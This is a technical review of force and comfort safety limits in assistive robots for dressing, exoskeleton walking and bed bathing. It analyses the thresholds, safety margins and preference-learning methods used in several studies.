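Ten able-bodied adults took part in 480 trials, holding their arms still. When the robot looked 0.2 seconds ahead, it pulled the sleeve past the elbow without reaching 10 N in 98.75 per cent of trials. When it looked only 0.01 seconds ahead, it succeeded in 1.25 per cent, because all 28 movements had nearly the same predicted force and the robot kept pulling against the elbow until the monitor stopped it. The robot had to look further ahead to avoid snagging the sleeve on the fist. It succeeded in 97.5 per cent of those trials at 0.2 seconds but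 only 26.25 per cent at 0.05 seconds, although 0.05 seconds had been enough for the elbow.

### A constraint on the predicted force

In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) treated the predicted force as a constraint instead of a penalty. They first trained a vision policy in simulation on many body shapes, arm poses and garments. The policy takes a 3D point cloud of the garment, arm and gripper, and outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper. The reward depended mainly on the length of arm the garment covered.

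Simulated cloth forces were too inaccurate to carry over to a real robot, so Sun and colleagues trained the force model on 264 real dressing trials with 11 people. The model takes the point cloud, the last five force readings and a candidate action, and predicts the force at the next time step. At each step the robot then looks for the action a that solves

maximize π(a | o) subject to d(o, F, a) ≤ τ.

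Here π(a | o) is the probability that the vision policy assigns to action a given the point cloud o, F stands for the recent force readings, d is the predicted force and τ is the limit. The program samples a set of actions, some from the policy and some at random, and discards those with a predicted force above τ. The robot executes the most probable remaining action, which is roughly the permitted action closest to the policy's choice. If none remains, it executes the sampled action with the lowest predicted force, even though that force is above τ.

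In the trials with people, τ was 5.4 N for every participant. This is about a thirtieth of ISO's limit for slow contact with the forearm. Sun and colleagues chose it based on the forces in earlier successful, safe dressing trials, and expected participants to find it comfortable. It therefore reflects how hard this robot needs to pull to dress someone, not how much force people tolerate. A separate safety stop ended a trial if the measured force exceeded 15 N.

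Before the human trials, Sun and colleagues compared several places to apply the limit. They trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another with different cloth forces. The force unit does not correspond to newtons.

| Method | Share of arm covered | Average force above the limit | Training runs in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy with force filter | 74% | 2.65 | 225 |
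| Vision policy alone | 77% | 45.45 | 0 |
| Vision policy plus a learned correction, with a force penalty | 77% | 24.60 | 8,190 |
| Policy using vision and force, with a force penalty | 58% | 7.51 | 7,987 |
| Policy using vision and force, with Lagrangian training | 52% | 4.83 | 8,278 |

The filter had the lowest excess force and covered nearly as much of the arm as the best methods. It also needed far less data from the second simulator, because learning to predict a force is easier than learning to dress someone. Of the two penalty-trained policies, the one that dressed well exceeded the limit by nine times as much as the filter.

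### The trial with ten people

Ten new participants, aged 19 to 36, each took part in 24 trials with a hospital gown and a cardigan. Sun and colleagues compared the filter with the vision policy alone and with a version that mixed in random actions. The robot covered an average of 81 per cent of the arm with the filter and 71 per cent with either alternative. The average excess over 5.4 N was 0.089 N with the filter, compared with 0.34 N and 0.39 N without it. Participants typically agreed that the force was appropriate and the process comfortable, and they rated the filtered robot significantly higher than both alternatives.

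In this case the limit also improved the dressing. Real garments stretch less and rub more than simulated ones, so the sleeve often snagged under the vision policy. Snags raise the predicted force, so the filter steered the robot away from them.

The robot stopped at 15 N, so no time step could exceed the limit by more than 9.6 N. An excess of 0.089 N, averaged over all time steps, therefore means that at least about 1 per cent of steps exceeded the limit. The actual violation rate can't be calculated from this average.

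Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to errors in the force model and to steps on which no sampled action was allowed. Judging from their figures, both seem to have contributed. The measured excess on any step can't be larger than the predicted excess plus the prediction error, which averaged 0.048 N with the new participants. If that average covers the same steps as the 0.089 N excess, then at least 0.041 N of the excess, nearly half, came from steps on which even the predicted force was too high. Those were the 4 per cent of steps on which the robot found no permitted action and took the least forceful one it had sampled. A more accurate force model would not have made those actions safe, but sampling more actions might have found better ones.

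The error of 0.048 N also measures only the difference between the predicted force and the robot's own force reading. If that reading is wrong or doesn't include the squeeze of a tight cuff, the prediction is further from the actual force on the body. Zhang and colleagues list both reliable force estimates and mechanisms that enforce hard limits at run time as requirements for force safety.

Predictions from a physics simulation of the cloth can also be wrong. Liu, Han and Wang (2026), in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, simulate a coat fast enough to guide two robot arms while they put it on someone. The simulation needs the coat's mass, stiffness and friction as inputs, and an error in any of them makes the prediction wrong.

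### Arms that move

Sun and colleagues asked participants to keep their arms still, which many people who need help with dressing can't do for long. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of filter on moving arms in simulation in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*. The vision policy covered 37 per cent of the upper arm on average with the filter and 36 per cent without it. The filter can't predict where the arm will move next, and an arm that moves away can pull the garment tight after the robot has chosen an action that seemed gentle.

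Their alternative feeds the measured force into the policy. They recorded 192 real trials in which eight people moved their arms while the vision policy dressed them, then used the recordings to fine-tune that policy. In the new network, the current force reading scales and shifts the visual features, so the policy can act differently on the same image depending on how hard the sleeve is pulling. The fine-tuned policy covered 64 per cent of the upper arm in simulation.

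The fine-tuning reward combines learned progress with a penalty on force. To learn progress, Hao and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 8,000 comparisons of camera images. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, judged which image showed better dressing in half of them, and the other half simply favoured the later image. Nobody was asked about comfort. The force penalty is

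0.1 × min(1, F/8)²,

where F is the measured force in newtons. It reaches its maximum of 0.1 at 8 N, the 95th percentile of the recorded forces, and stays there. A pull of 17 N therefore costs no more than one of 8 N, and the total reward can range from −1 to 1. Unlike the filter, the new policy has no limit on predicted force. The hard limit is a stop at 18 N of measured force, a figure that Hao and colleagues based on the earlier 15 N stop.

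Twelve people took part in 264 trials with two long-sleeved garments that were new to the robot. They waved, used a phone, scratched their heads or improvised while the robot dressed them. Across its 168 trials, the new policy covered 85 per cent of the whole arm and 74 per cent of the upper arm. It did worst when people lowered their arms, covering only 40 per cent of the upper arm, probably because the sleeve hid the arm and people pulled hard against the robot. In a direct comparison with 48 trials per method, participants rated the new policy's force as more appropriate than that of the filtered robot or the vision policy alone.

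Hao and colleagues do not report the forces measured in this study or how often the 18 N stop ended a trial. The results show that the robot dressed moving people better and that they found its force acceptable, but not that it pulled with less force. Each decision took about a second, too slow for the policy to react to a sudden tug, so the stop and the arm's built-in compliance had to handle those.

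Newer work has moved further from force limits. *Dressing in Motion*, by an unrelated team (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that tracks the uncovered part of the arm with a camera and shifts the robot's path to follow it. In tests with nine people, the system covered 88 per cent of the arm on average. The policy receives no force readings, and the safety threshold for force at the tool is 120 N. That is below ISO's 160 N limit for the forearm but above the 100 N that Behrens and colleagues proposed for slow pressing on the forearm.

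### The margin a prediction needs

Sun and colleagues suggest that their filter use a buffer below the force limit to allow for prediction errors. The required size of the buffer depends on the errors and on how often the robot is allowed to exceed the limit.

Suppose that the limit is 10 N and the force model's error has a standard deviation of 2 N. Assume also that the true force is normally distributed around the predicted one. An action with a predicted force of exactly 10 N then exceeds the limit half the time. If the filter instead rejects every prediction above 10 − m newtons, an action at that lower threshold exceeds 10 N with probability

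P(F > 10) = 1 − Φ(m/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

| Chance of exceeding 10 N, per action | Margin m | Highest predicted force allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 N | 10 N |
| 16% | 2.0 N | 8.0 N |
| 5% | 3.3 N | 6.7 N |
| 1% | 4.7 N | 5.3 N |
| 0.1% | 6.2 N | 3.8 N |

These chances apply to a single action, and a trial in Hao and colleagues' study could have 80 actions. If every action were at the threshold and the errors were independent, a 1 per cent chance per action would mean a violation in 55 per cent of trials. Reducing that to 1 per cent of trials would require a margin of 7.3 N, leaving only 2.7 N for pulling the sleeve. With a threshold that low, the robot would also be left without a permitted action more often.

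*Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) uses a margin of this kind for a gripper that handles objects such as raw tofu. The method estimates the sensor's error and the force model's error separately and combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, standard deviations of 1.2 N and 1.6 N combine to 2 N. In the experiments, the margin was one combined standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, the actual force has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding the limit when the predicted force is one margin below it, which may be acceptable for tofu but not for a person's arm.

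Prediction errors in dressing are probably not normally distributed, because snags are rare and produce large errors. If engineers know only that the error averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, the best general bound is Cantelli's inequality, P(error ≥ m) ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²). Guaranteeing at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit per action would then require a margin of 19.9 N, twice the limit, and guaranteeing 5 per cent would require 8.7 N.

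Choosing among several actions can increase the risk of exceeding the force limit, because the filter is more likely to pass an action whose force the model underestimates. Suppose that ten candidate actions would each produce 12 N. Without a margin, each has a 16 per cent chance of a prediction below the 10 N limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 82 per cent. Sampling more actions helps when the filter rejects every candidate, but it also raises the chance that an action over the limit passes.

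Engineers can avoid assuming a distribution by setting the threshold from recorded failures. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, did this for a robot that tilts an opaque bottle and must not spill rice. They used 50 recorded spills to set a threshold that should let through about 12 per cent of spills. In new trials with a full bottle, the robot spilled 14 per cent of the time, both with a camera alone and with an added touch sensor. The camera could not show whether the bottle was full, so the camera-only robot had to be far more cautious. With an empty bottle, it allowed 18 per cent of harmless pours, while the robot with the touch sensor allowed 60 per cent.

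For a dressing robot, engineers could record the model's largest underestimate of force in each test trial and choose a margin that covers nearly all of these errors. They would need at least 99 test trials for a violation rate of 1 per cent, and later trials would have to resemble the test trials. The test participants should also be people who did not supply the force model's training data, because the model's average error in Sun and colleagues' study was almost eight times as large for new participants as for those who had.

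## Exoskeleton gaits chosen by comfort from a precomputed library

A dressing robot has to predict the force of each pull as it works, because cloth and arms behave differently every time. Walking repeats the same movement, so engineers can compute and check many gaits in advance, then choose among them based on the user's comfort. Researchers at Caltech tried this with Atalante, Wandercraft's powered exoskeleton, which straps onto both legs and moves them with 12 motorized joints. It lets people with paralysed legs walk without crutches and without having to supply any effort.

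### What the library guarantees

A gait library is a set of walking movements computed over a grid of settings, such as step length and step duration. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that computes each movement by searching for joint motions that minimize a quantity, often the energy needed per distance, while satisfying several constraints. The most important constraint is that the motion must still follow the planned pattern after a foot hits the ground and the joint speeds jump. If it does, and the controller tracks the pattern properly, a theorem guarantees stable periodic walking.

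The other constraints are physical limits on the movement, such as limits on step length and foot height. Joint limits would fit the same form, and the designers may well have included them, but neither this paper nor its two successors mentions them or any limit on the pressure under the straps. The documented guarantee is therefore that the exoskeleton walks steadily, at least in the model. The user has to judge whether a gait jolts the hips or makes a strap dig in.

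The gaits are also slow. In the largest of the comfort searches described below, steps were 8 to 18 cm long and took 0.85 to 1.15 seconds, so even the fastest combination moved at about 0.2 m/s.

### Two searches for the most comfortable gait

CoSpar, the algorithm that Tucker and colleagues introduced in the same paper, searches for one user's favourite gait by modelling how much the user would like each gait. Before each trial, it draws a random utility function that fits the user's feedback so far, and the user walks with the gait that this function ranks highest. The user then compares the gait with the previous one and may suggest a change, such as a longer step. The draws vary widely at first, so the user tries varied gaits, but they become more similar over time, and the trials concentrate on gaits the user is likely to enjoy.

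Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits chosen from 15 step lengths. Afterwards they walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the order the model predicted, which would happen by chance one time in 216.

LineCoSpar extends the search to six settings: step length, duration, width and height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Updating a model of every combination between trials would take too long, so the program searches only a random line of gaits through the current favourite, plus the gaits that already have feedback. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a test with six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton. After 30 trials, each person compared the predicted favourite with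 four random gaits. Four people preferred the predicted favourite every time and one preferred it three times out of four, but the sixth preferred three of the four random gaits.

Preferred step lengths ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 cm, almost the full range available. Users even differed over stability, with one user's choices fitting a measure that favours keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot and another preferring gaits closer to a controlled fall from step to step.

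Neither algorithm has a threshold for unacceptable gaits, so both can try any gait in the library. The only protection built into the method is the set of checks made when the library was computed. User suggestions aren't a reliable safeguard. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), who combined these algorithms in the *POLAR* software toolbox, note that someone may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable.

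### The region of avoidance

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) designed ROIAL (Region of Interest Active Learning) to learn how a user feels about the whole range of gaits, not just to find the best one. Exploring that widely would repeatedly expose people to gaits they hate, so the algorithm also learns which gaits to avoid.

It models the user's utility f, a score for how much they like each gait, as a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, under which similar gaits are likely to have similar scores. For each gait a, the model gives an estimated score f̂(a) and a standard deviation σ̂(a) for its uncertainty. Feedback on one gait also changes the estimates for similar gaits. In the version used here, the correlation between two gaits' scores is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.01 at three.

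The user gives two kinds of feedback. ROIAL fits pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, plus a setting for how noisy the answers are. Because comparisons alone can't show where unacceptable gaits begin, the user also rates every gait with one of four labels:

- Very bad: the gait feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the user never wants to repeat it.
- Bad: the user dislikes it but doesn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
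- Neutral: the user would be willing to try it again.
- Good: the user would be willing to walk with it for a long time.

Three thresholds, b₁ < b₂ < b₃, divide the utility scale into these categories. The region of avoidance contains every gait with a utility below b₁, and the remaining gaits form the region of interest. Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, so the algorithm learns which gaits fall below b₁.

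Ratings are noisy too. In the model, a user rates a gait "very bad" with probability g((b₁ − f(a)) / c_o), where g(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) and c_o is the noise in the ratings. With b₁ = 0 and c_o = 0.2, a gait with a true utility of −0.2 gets the worst rating 73 per cent of the time and a better rating than its utility warrants the other 27 per cent.

### The rule that admits a gait

Before each trial, ROIAL draws a random subset of the gaits and keeps those that satisfy

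f̂(a) + λσ̂(a) > b₁.

It chooses from these the gait whose rating and comparison should reveal the most about the user's utility. It favours gaits for which the model can't predict the user's answer but the user should be able to answer easily.

The algorithm adds λ times a gait's uncertainty to its estimated utility and compares the sum with a threshold, so the sign of λ determines whether uncertainty counts for or against the gait. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a gait has an estimated utility of −0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the sum is −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05, so the algorithm admits the gait. With λ = −0.45, it is −0.2 − 0.225 = −0.425, so the algorithm rejects it.

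In the model, each utility is normally distributed, so each value of λ corresponds to a minimum probability that an admitted gait is outside the region of avoidance.

| λ | Minimum chance that the gait is acceptable | Lowest estimate admitted (uncertainty 0.5, threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | −0.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| −0.45 | 67% | 0.23 |
| −2 | 98% | 1.00 |
| −3.1 | 99.9% | 1.55 |

A positive λ is optimistic because it counts uncertainty in a gait's favour. λ = 0.5 admits the gait in the example, which has only a 34 per cent chance of being acceptable. A negative λ is pessimistic, but −0.45 is only mildly so, because it still admits gaits with almost a one-in-three chance of being very bad.

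### Methods that need confidence first

Safe exploration methods are much more pessimistic. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the best known, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* and tested it on data from therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) used the same safety rule in a successor, StageOpt, in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

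Both methods start from a small "seed" set of actions already known to be safe. They need one because a model without data can't be confident about anything. ROIAL, by contrast, picks its first gait at random. For each action tried, a safe method calculates a pessimistic estimate, f̂ − βσ̂, where β depends on how small the chance of failure has to be. It also assumes a maximum rate L at which safety can change between neighbouring actions. A new action x′ counts as safe if some safe action x satisfies

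(pessimistic estimate at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold.

Suppose a 12 cm step has a pessimistic comfort estimate of 0.4, the threshold is 0, and comfort changes by at most 0.2 per centimetre. Steps from 10 to 14 cm then count as safe. If the user tries 14 cm and its pessimistic estimate is 0.3, the safe range extends to 15.5 cm. Under these assumptions, the user never has to try a step length that might be unacceptable.

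Because of this caution, the search can't reach 17 cm steps that the user would love if the user would hate steps of 15 to 16 cm. If L is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the safe range hardly grows. Still, when Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries, it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy.

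### ROIAL in simulation and with three people

Li and colleagues tested several values of λ on 50 artificial utility functions. At lower values, the algorithm tried actions in the region of avoidance less often. With a mildly cautious λ of −0.45, it predicted preferences among acceptable actions about as well as a version that could try anything, and it predicted ratings slightly better. The simulations do not show whether this holds for the much stricter values that a safety guarantee would need.

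Three non-disabled people then tried the algorithm in Atalante. Four settings (step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch) gave 1,750 possible gaits. Each person walked with 40 of them, 30 to train the model and 10 to check its predictions.

The paper gives λ as +0.45 for this trial, the opposite sign from the value that did well in simulation. The positive sign fits the paper's description of its rule as optimistic, but a minus sign may have been omitted by mistake. With +0.45, the algorithm can choose a gait with up to a 67 per cent chance of being very bad, compared with 33 per cent for −0.45. If all 40 gaits were at that limit, the user would experience about 27 very bad ones with +0.45 and 13 with −0.45. Most gaits would probably be well below the limit, so the real numbers should be lower.

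Most of the predicted ratings in the checking phase were within one category of the user's actual rating, which is a lenient test with only four categories. If users gave all four ratings equally often, random predictions spread evenly over "bad", "neutral" and "good" would pass two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues also left out gaits that the model predicted to be very bad, to spare the users, so the check can't show how many of those gaits were actually acceptable.

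The learned utilities still showed differences between people. All three strongly disliked the lowest settings for pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Pelvis pitch seemed to matter most to the one person who had never used an exoskeleton.

### When a bad gait is tolerable

Li and colleagues argue that safe exploration methods treat every unsafe action as catastrophic, which makes them too conservative when an occasional bad gait is tolerable. The argument is reasonable for their volunteers. The exoskeleton walks slowly, the library contains only gaits computed to be stable, and users in the CoSpar and LineCoSpar trials decided when to stop each walk. An able-bodied person who dislikes a gait can feel the problem within a few steps and stop, so the experience is unpleasant but brief. They can then give the gait the worst rating, and the model learns from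 it.

The argument depends on the user feeling the problem, and many of the people Atalante is meant for have little or no sensation in their legs. If a strap digs into their shin, they may still rate the gait as good. The model then raises its estimate for that gait and similar ones, so a comfort optimizer will choose them more often. A more negative λ doesn't solve this, because it makes the rule more conservative about reported comfort rather than physical harm. SafeOpt would fail in the same way if its only measure of safety were the user's comfort rating.

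A user who rates a gait after a short walk can't tell that a strap will damage their skin after an hour. Injuries to skin or bone persist after the user stops the trial, so a single bad gait can have far worse consequences than a low rating.

For these users, the limits need to be based on instrument measurements. StageOpt allows several safety functions, each with its own threshold, so one could be the pressure measured under a strap and another the user's comfort. Designers could also measure strap pressures for each gait and remove any gait that exceeds a pressure limit before learning begins. An optimistic rule would then be much easier to justify for the remaining gaits, because a wrong guess about comfort could no longer lead to excessive strap pressure.

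The worst rating also combines feeling unsafe with feeling uncomfortable, and neither feeling is the same as being unsafe. A stable gait that an experienced user enjoys may frighten a beginner. Li and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions about gait preferences require trials with people who have complete motor paraplegia.

### Newer exoskeletons and prostheses

Recent exoskeleton studies often fix the assistance strength, or restrict it to a narrow range, and let users choose the rest. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) prepared 40 random torque profiles for a partial-assistance hip exoskeleton. They kept the peak torque between 5 and 8 newton-metres (N m) for comfort, although the motors can produce 32 N m. At a thigh strap 40 cm from the hip, 8 N m is a force of about 20 N. Eight healthy people each made 12 comparisons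 while walking.

The torque range matters because the learned reward is a weighted sum of the profile's six features, so it can't represent a preference for moderate torque. If the weight on peak torque is positive, more torque always scores higher, and only the 8 N m limit prevents the learner from favouring 20 or 30 N m.

*User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used no learned reward. Eleven healthy people used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while its peak torque stayed at 12 N m. They took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, and walking with it used 16.6 per cent less energy than walking with the torque set to zero. Fitting no reward avoids reward misidentification, but the users did not search thoroughly. They nearly always changed one timing at a time, and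 several explored only part of the available range.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of trials. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of comparisons, with a validation accuracy of 90.7 per cent. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, reused a person's answers across walking speeds and lifting loads. With five trials per condition, this raised the correlation between the estimated preferences and those learned from the full data from 0.64 to 0.72 for an ankle exoskeleton and from 0.48 to 0.53 for an elbow one. They reanalysed existing data from nine healthy adults, so the benefit during live tuning is unproven. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between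 conditions, sharing answers made the estimates worse. A setting that is comfortable at one speed may therefore need to be checked again at another.

A prosthesis study shows why limits on the settings may not be enough. In *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune a powered knee toward target knee angles, without asking about preferences. The program could change only four settings that the manufacturer provides for prosthetists, and by no more than 15 per cent of their range at a time. Three non-disabled people wore the knee on an adapter, and all four trials reached their targets within 4.2 minutes of walking, but one participant stumbled early in both of his trials. He recovered each time, and he wore an overhead harness in case he fell. Someone tuning a prosthesis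 at home would not have that protection.

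## PrioriTouch: comfort thresholds for each body part in bed bathing

A robot arm that washes a person in bed touches several parts of the body at once, and those parts change as it moves, unlike the straps of an exoskeleton, which stay in place. When the arm reaches across the person to wipe an upper arm, reducing the force on the torso may increase the force on the shoulder. Researchers at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute designed *PrioriTouch* to learn from what the person says which body part's comfort threshold should take priority in such cases.

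### Thresholds scaled from pain data

Before the person has given any feedback, the robot needs a starting threshold for each body part:

f_max = 0.7 × f_pain × S.

Here f_pain is the pain limit that Behrens and colleagues proposed for that part, and 0.7 is a margin the designers chose. A 2026 bathing benchmark, covered in a later section, uses half that factor. The researchers calculated S, a sensitivity ratio between 0 and 1, by dividing the number of times people in a survey accepted robot touch on that part by the number for the most accepted part.

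The pain limit for slow pressing on the forearm is 100 N. If people accepted touch there half as often as on the most accepted part, S would be 0.5 and the threshold would be 0.7 × 100 × 0.5 = 35 N.

The survey covered 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a soft, inflated helper robot and imagined it touching them to give practical help, respond to an emergency or show sympathy. They then marked where it could touch them on a body map with 37 regions. They chose the arms and hands most often, and rarely the buttocks or genitals. They favoured the back when they pictured the robot bracing them.

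S reflects where people would accept contact, because nobody in this survey felt a robot's touch, but the formula converts it into how hard the robot may press. This makes sense for an arm that brushes past the buttocks by accident, but a robot could hardly wash them with a threshold near zero.

Other thresholds may be too high. Three-quarters of people feel pain at or below the pain limits, and a factor of 0.7 only partly corrects for that. The curves that Behrens and colleagues fitted for slow pressing with a foam disc give these estimates:

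| Body part | Ratio S | Threshold | Estimated share in pain at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm | 0.5 | 35 N | 4% of men, 10% of women |
| Forearm | 1 | 70 N | 37% of men, 60% of women |
| Abdomen | 0.5 | 21 N | 11% of men, 38% of women |
| Abdomen | 1 | 42 N | 48% of men, 83% of women |

Arms and hands were the most popular choice, so the forearm's real ratio is probably closer to 1 than to 0.5. A padded robot arm may spread its load over more skin than the disc did, which could lower these shares. But a comfort threshold of 70 N would probably still allow forces that hurt many users.

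### A strict order of goals

The robot has one goal for each body part that it touches, which is to keep the force within the threshold, and another for the sponge, which is to follow a planned path. A method called hierarchical operational space control combines the goals by adding up joint torques:

τ = τ₁ + N₂τ₂ + N₃τ₃ + …

The top-ranked goal contributes its torques, τ₁, unchanged. The matrix N₂ removes from τ₂ whatever would disturb the first goal, N₃ removes from τ₃ whatever would disturb the first two, and so on.

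Suppose an arm can make two movements, x and y, and each millimetre of either pushes it a millimetre deeper into the person's forearm. If the forearm ranks first, lower-ranked goals can use only movements in which x and y cancel out. When the goal for the abdomen requires x = 4 and y = 0, the matrix leaves x = 2 and y = −2, so the abdomen gets part of the relief it needs. When that goal requires x = 3 and y = 3, the matrix leaves no movement at all. The real controller works on the same principle but also accounts for the masses of the arm's links. Low-ranked goals can quickly run out of usable movements, because an arm with seven joints has only one free movement left once its hand holds a fixed position and angle.

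For each contact, the controller sets a target acceleration of −K × (f − f_max), where f is the measured force, f_max is the comfort threshold and K is a constant. When the force exceeds the threshold, this acceleration is directed away from the skin and increases with the excess. Because the correction starts only after the force passes the threshold, even the top-ranked contact can exceed it briefly. A control barrier function would slow the arm before the force reached the threshold.

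When the force is below the threshold, the same formula gives a positive number, which would press the arm further into the body until the force reached f_max. The stated goal penalizes only excess force, so the program presumably doesn't apply the formula at lower forces.

### Learning the order from complaints

People give feedback in ordinary words. The program converts a remark such as "my stomach hurts a bit" into a body part and one of four requests: a large decrease, a small decrease, a small increase or a large increase. In a separate test, 10 of 11 young adults preferred describing how they felt over specifying a change in newtons.

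A contextual bandit then learns the ranking. This is a learning program that observes a situation, makes a choice and receives a reward for it, without planning further ahead. The version in PrioriTouch, LinUCB-Rank, observes the largest force on each body part and the sponge's distance from its path. It fills the ranking from the top down. For each position, it scores the remaining body parts by

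estimated reward + α × uncertainty

and picks the highest. If the abdomen has an estimate of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the shoulder has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3, then with α = 1 the scores are 0.7 and 0.8, and the shoulder goes first. Like a positive λ in the exoskeleton trials, this rule favours options that the program knows little about.

Seven body parts can be ranked in 5,040 ways, but the program needs only 28 scores because it fills the positions one by one. Its observations include the parts already ranked, since each high-ranked goal leaves less freedom for the rest. The published pseudocode seems to contain a mistake. Neither the weights nor the observations in its scoring formula depend on which body part is being scored, so all candidates for a position would tie. The working program presumably keeps separate weights for each part, as the standard LinUCB algorithm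 does.

The learning step rewards rankings that prioritize the body part the person complained about and penalizes any force above a threshold.

### Trying new rankings in a simulated twin

A bandit algorithm has to try rankings that may turn out to be bad. Moving one body part up the order leaves the robot less freedom to control contact with the others, and the force on one of them could jump. The person would also have to endure repeated contacts and comment on each.

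PrioriTouch therefore explores in simulation. After a complaint, the robot changes the threshold for that body part, records the positions and forces, and withdraws to a preset safe posture. The program sets up a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and the person, in the recorded state. It tries rankings there until the learning settles, and then the robot resumes the wash. These pauses averaged 52 seconds and shrank to about 30 as the robot's estimates improved.

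The twin is useful only if its contacts resemble the real ones. When the researchers reduced the accuracy of its collision shapes to 75 per cent, the robot needed about 12 per cent more feedback, a modest increase. But the test varied the shape of the surfaces, not the softness of the flesh, which determines how fast the force rises. A less accurate twin could also lead to harder contact without the robot needing much more feedback.

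### Simulations, a maze and eight volunteers

In the simplest simulation, two to four spheres, each representing a body part, pushed against a stationary arm. With two spheres, a simpler bandit that scored each part independently learned about as quickly as LinUCB-Rank, but LinUCB-Rank needed less feedback when there were more spheres.

The researchers then simulated a sponge bath in which the arm touched seven body regions, using four paths and three simulated users with different preferences. They counted a violation for every time step with a force above a threshold. PrioriTouch had significantly fewer violations than a fixed priority order based on the survey, and fewer than a rule that always gave priority to the largest excess. An older controller that plans ahead with a model of the contacts had roughly three times as many violations as PrioriTouch. PrioriTouch still had some violations,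 and the count does not measure how far the forces exceeded the thresholds.

The hardware test replaced the person with a maze of upright cylinders, each with the threshold of a different body part. The arm could not reach its goal without touching them. When it exceeded a threshold, it withdrew, updated the ranking in the twin and continued. It made steady progress, but it updated the ranking only after pressing too hard, which could cause a person discomfort.

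Eight people without visible mobility limitations then lay still while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven preferred PrioriTouch to the largest-excess rule. If each person had chosen at random, seven or more of the eight would have picked PrioriTouch about 3.5 per cent of the time.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Largest-excess rule | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
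| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The ratings suggest that people preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it cleaned better. Comfort and safety were already rated near the top of the scale with the simpler rule, so this study could not have shown much improvement in either. One participant said that both methods got stuck at first but that PrioriTouch did well on its second attempt. The researchers report no contact forces for these trials.

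### A ranking does not limit the force

A strict order determines which threshold the robot exceeds first, but not how far it may exceed it. Suppose the robot's arm lies across a person's forearm (threshold 35 N) and abdomen (threshold 21 N), and tilting the robot's arm to take 1 N off the forearm adds 0.5 N to the abdomen.

| Forces before tilting (forearm / abdomen) | Forearm ranked first | Abdomen ranked first |
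|---|---|---|
| 45 N / 18 N | 35 N / 23 N | 39 N / 21 N |
| 75 N / 18 N | 35 N / 38 N | 69 N / 21 N |

In the first row, either ranking leaves one contact a few newtons over its threshold, and it is reasonable to let the person's preference decide which. In the second row, either ranking leaves the lower-ranked contact at nearly twice its threshold. Changing the ranking can't fix this, because tilting only moves the load from one contact to the other. The robot would have to lift its whole arm and abandon the stroke. The sponge's path is also a goal in the hierarchy, and if it ranks above the contacts, the robot can't lift its arm.

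If the arm touches one body part in several places, PrioriTouch compares only the largest of those forces with the threshold. Two contacts of 20 N on the abdomen would therefore be within a 21 N threshold, although the total force on the abdomen is 40 N.

*TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer controller from the same laboratory that sets one safe-force limit for all contacts and does not rank them. Its planner predicts the results of many candidate movements and penalizes forces above the limit. When a contact reaches the limit, the planner also alters every candidate so that none pushes further into that contact. Standing still always meets this condition, so it can be satisfied even when two contacts are at the limit. However, standing still leaves the force unchanged, and the condition has no effect until a contact reaches the limit.

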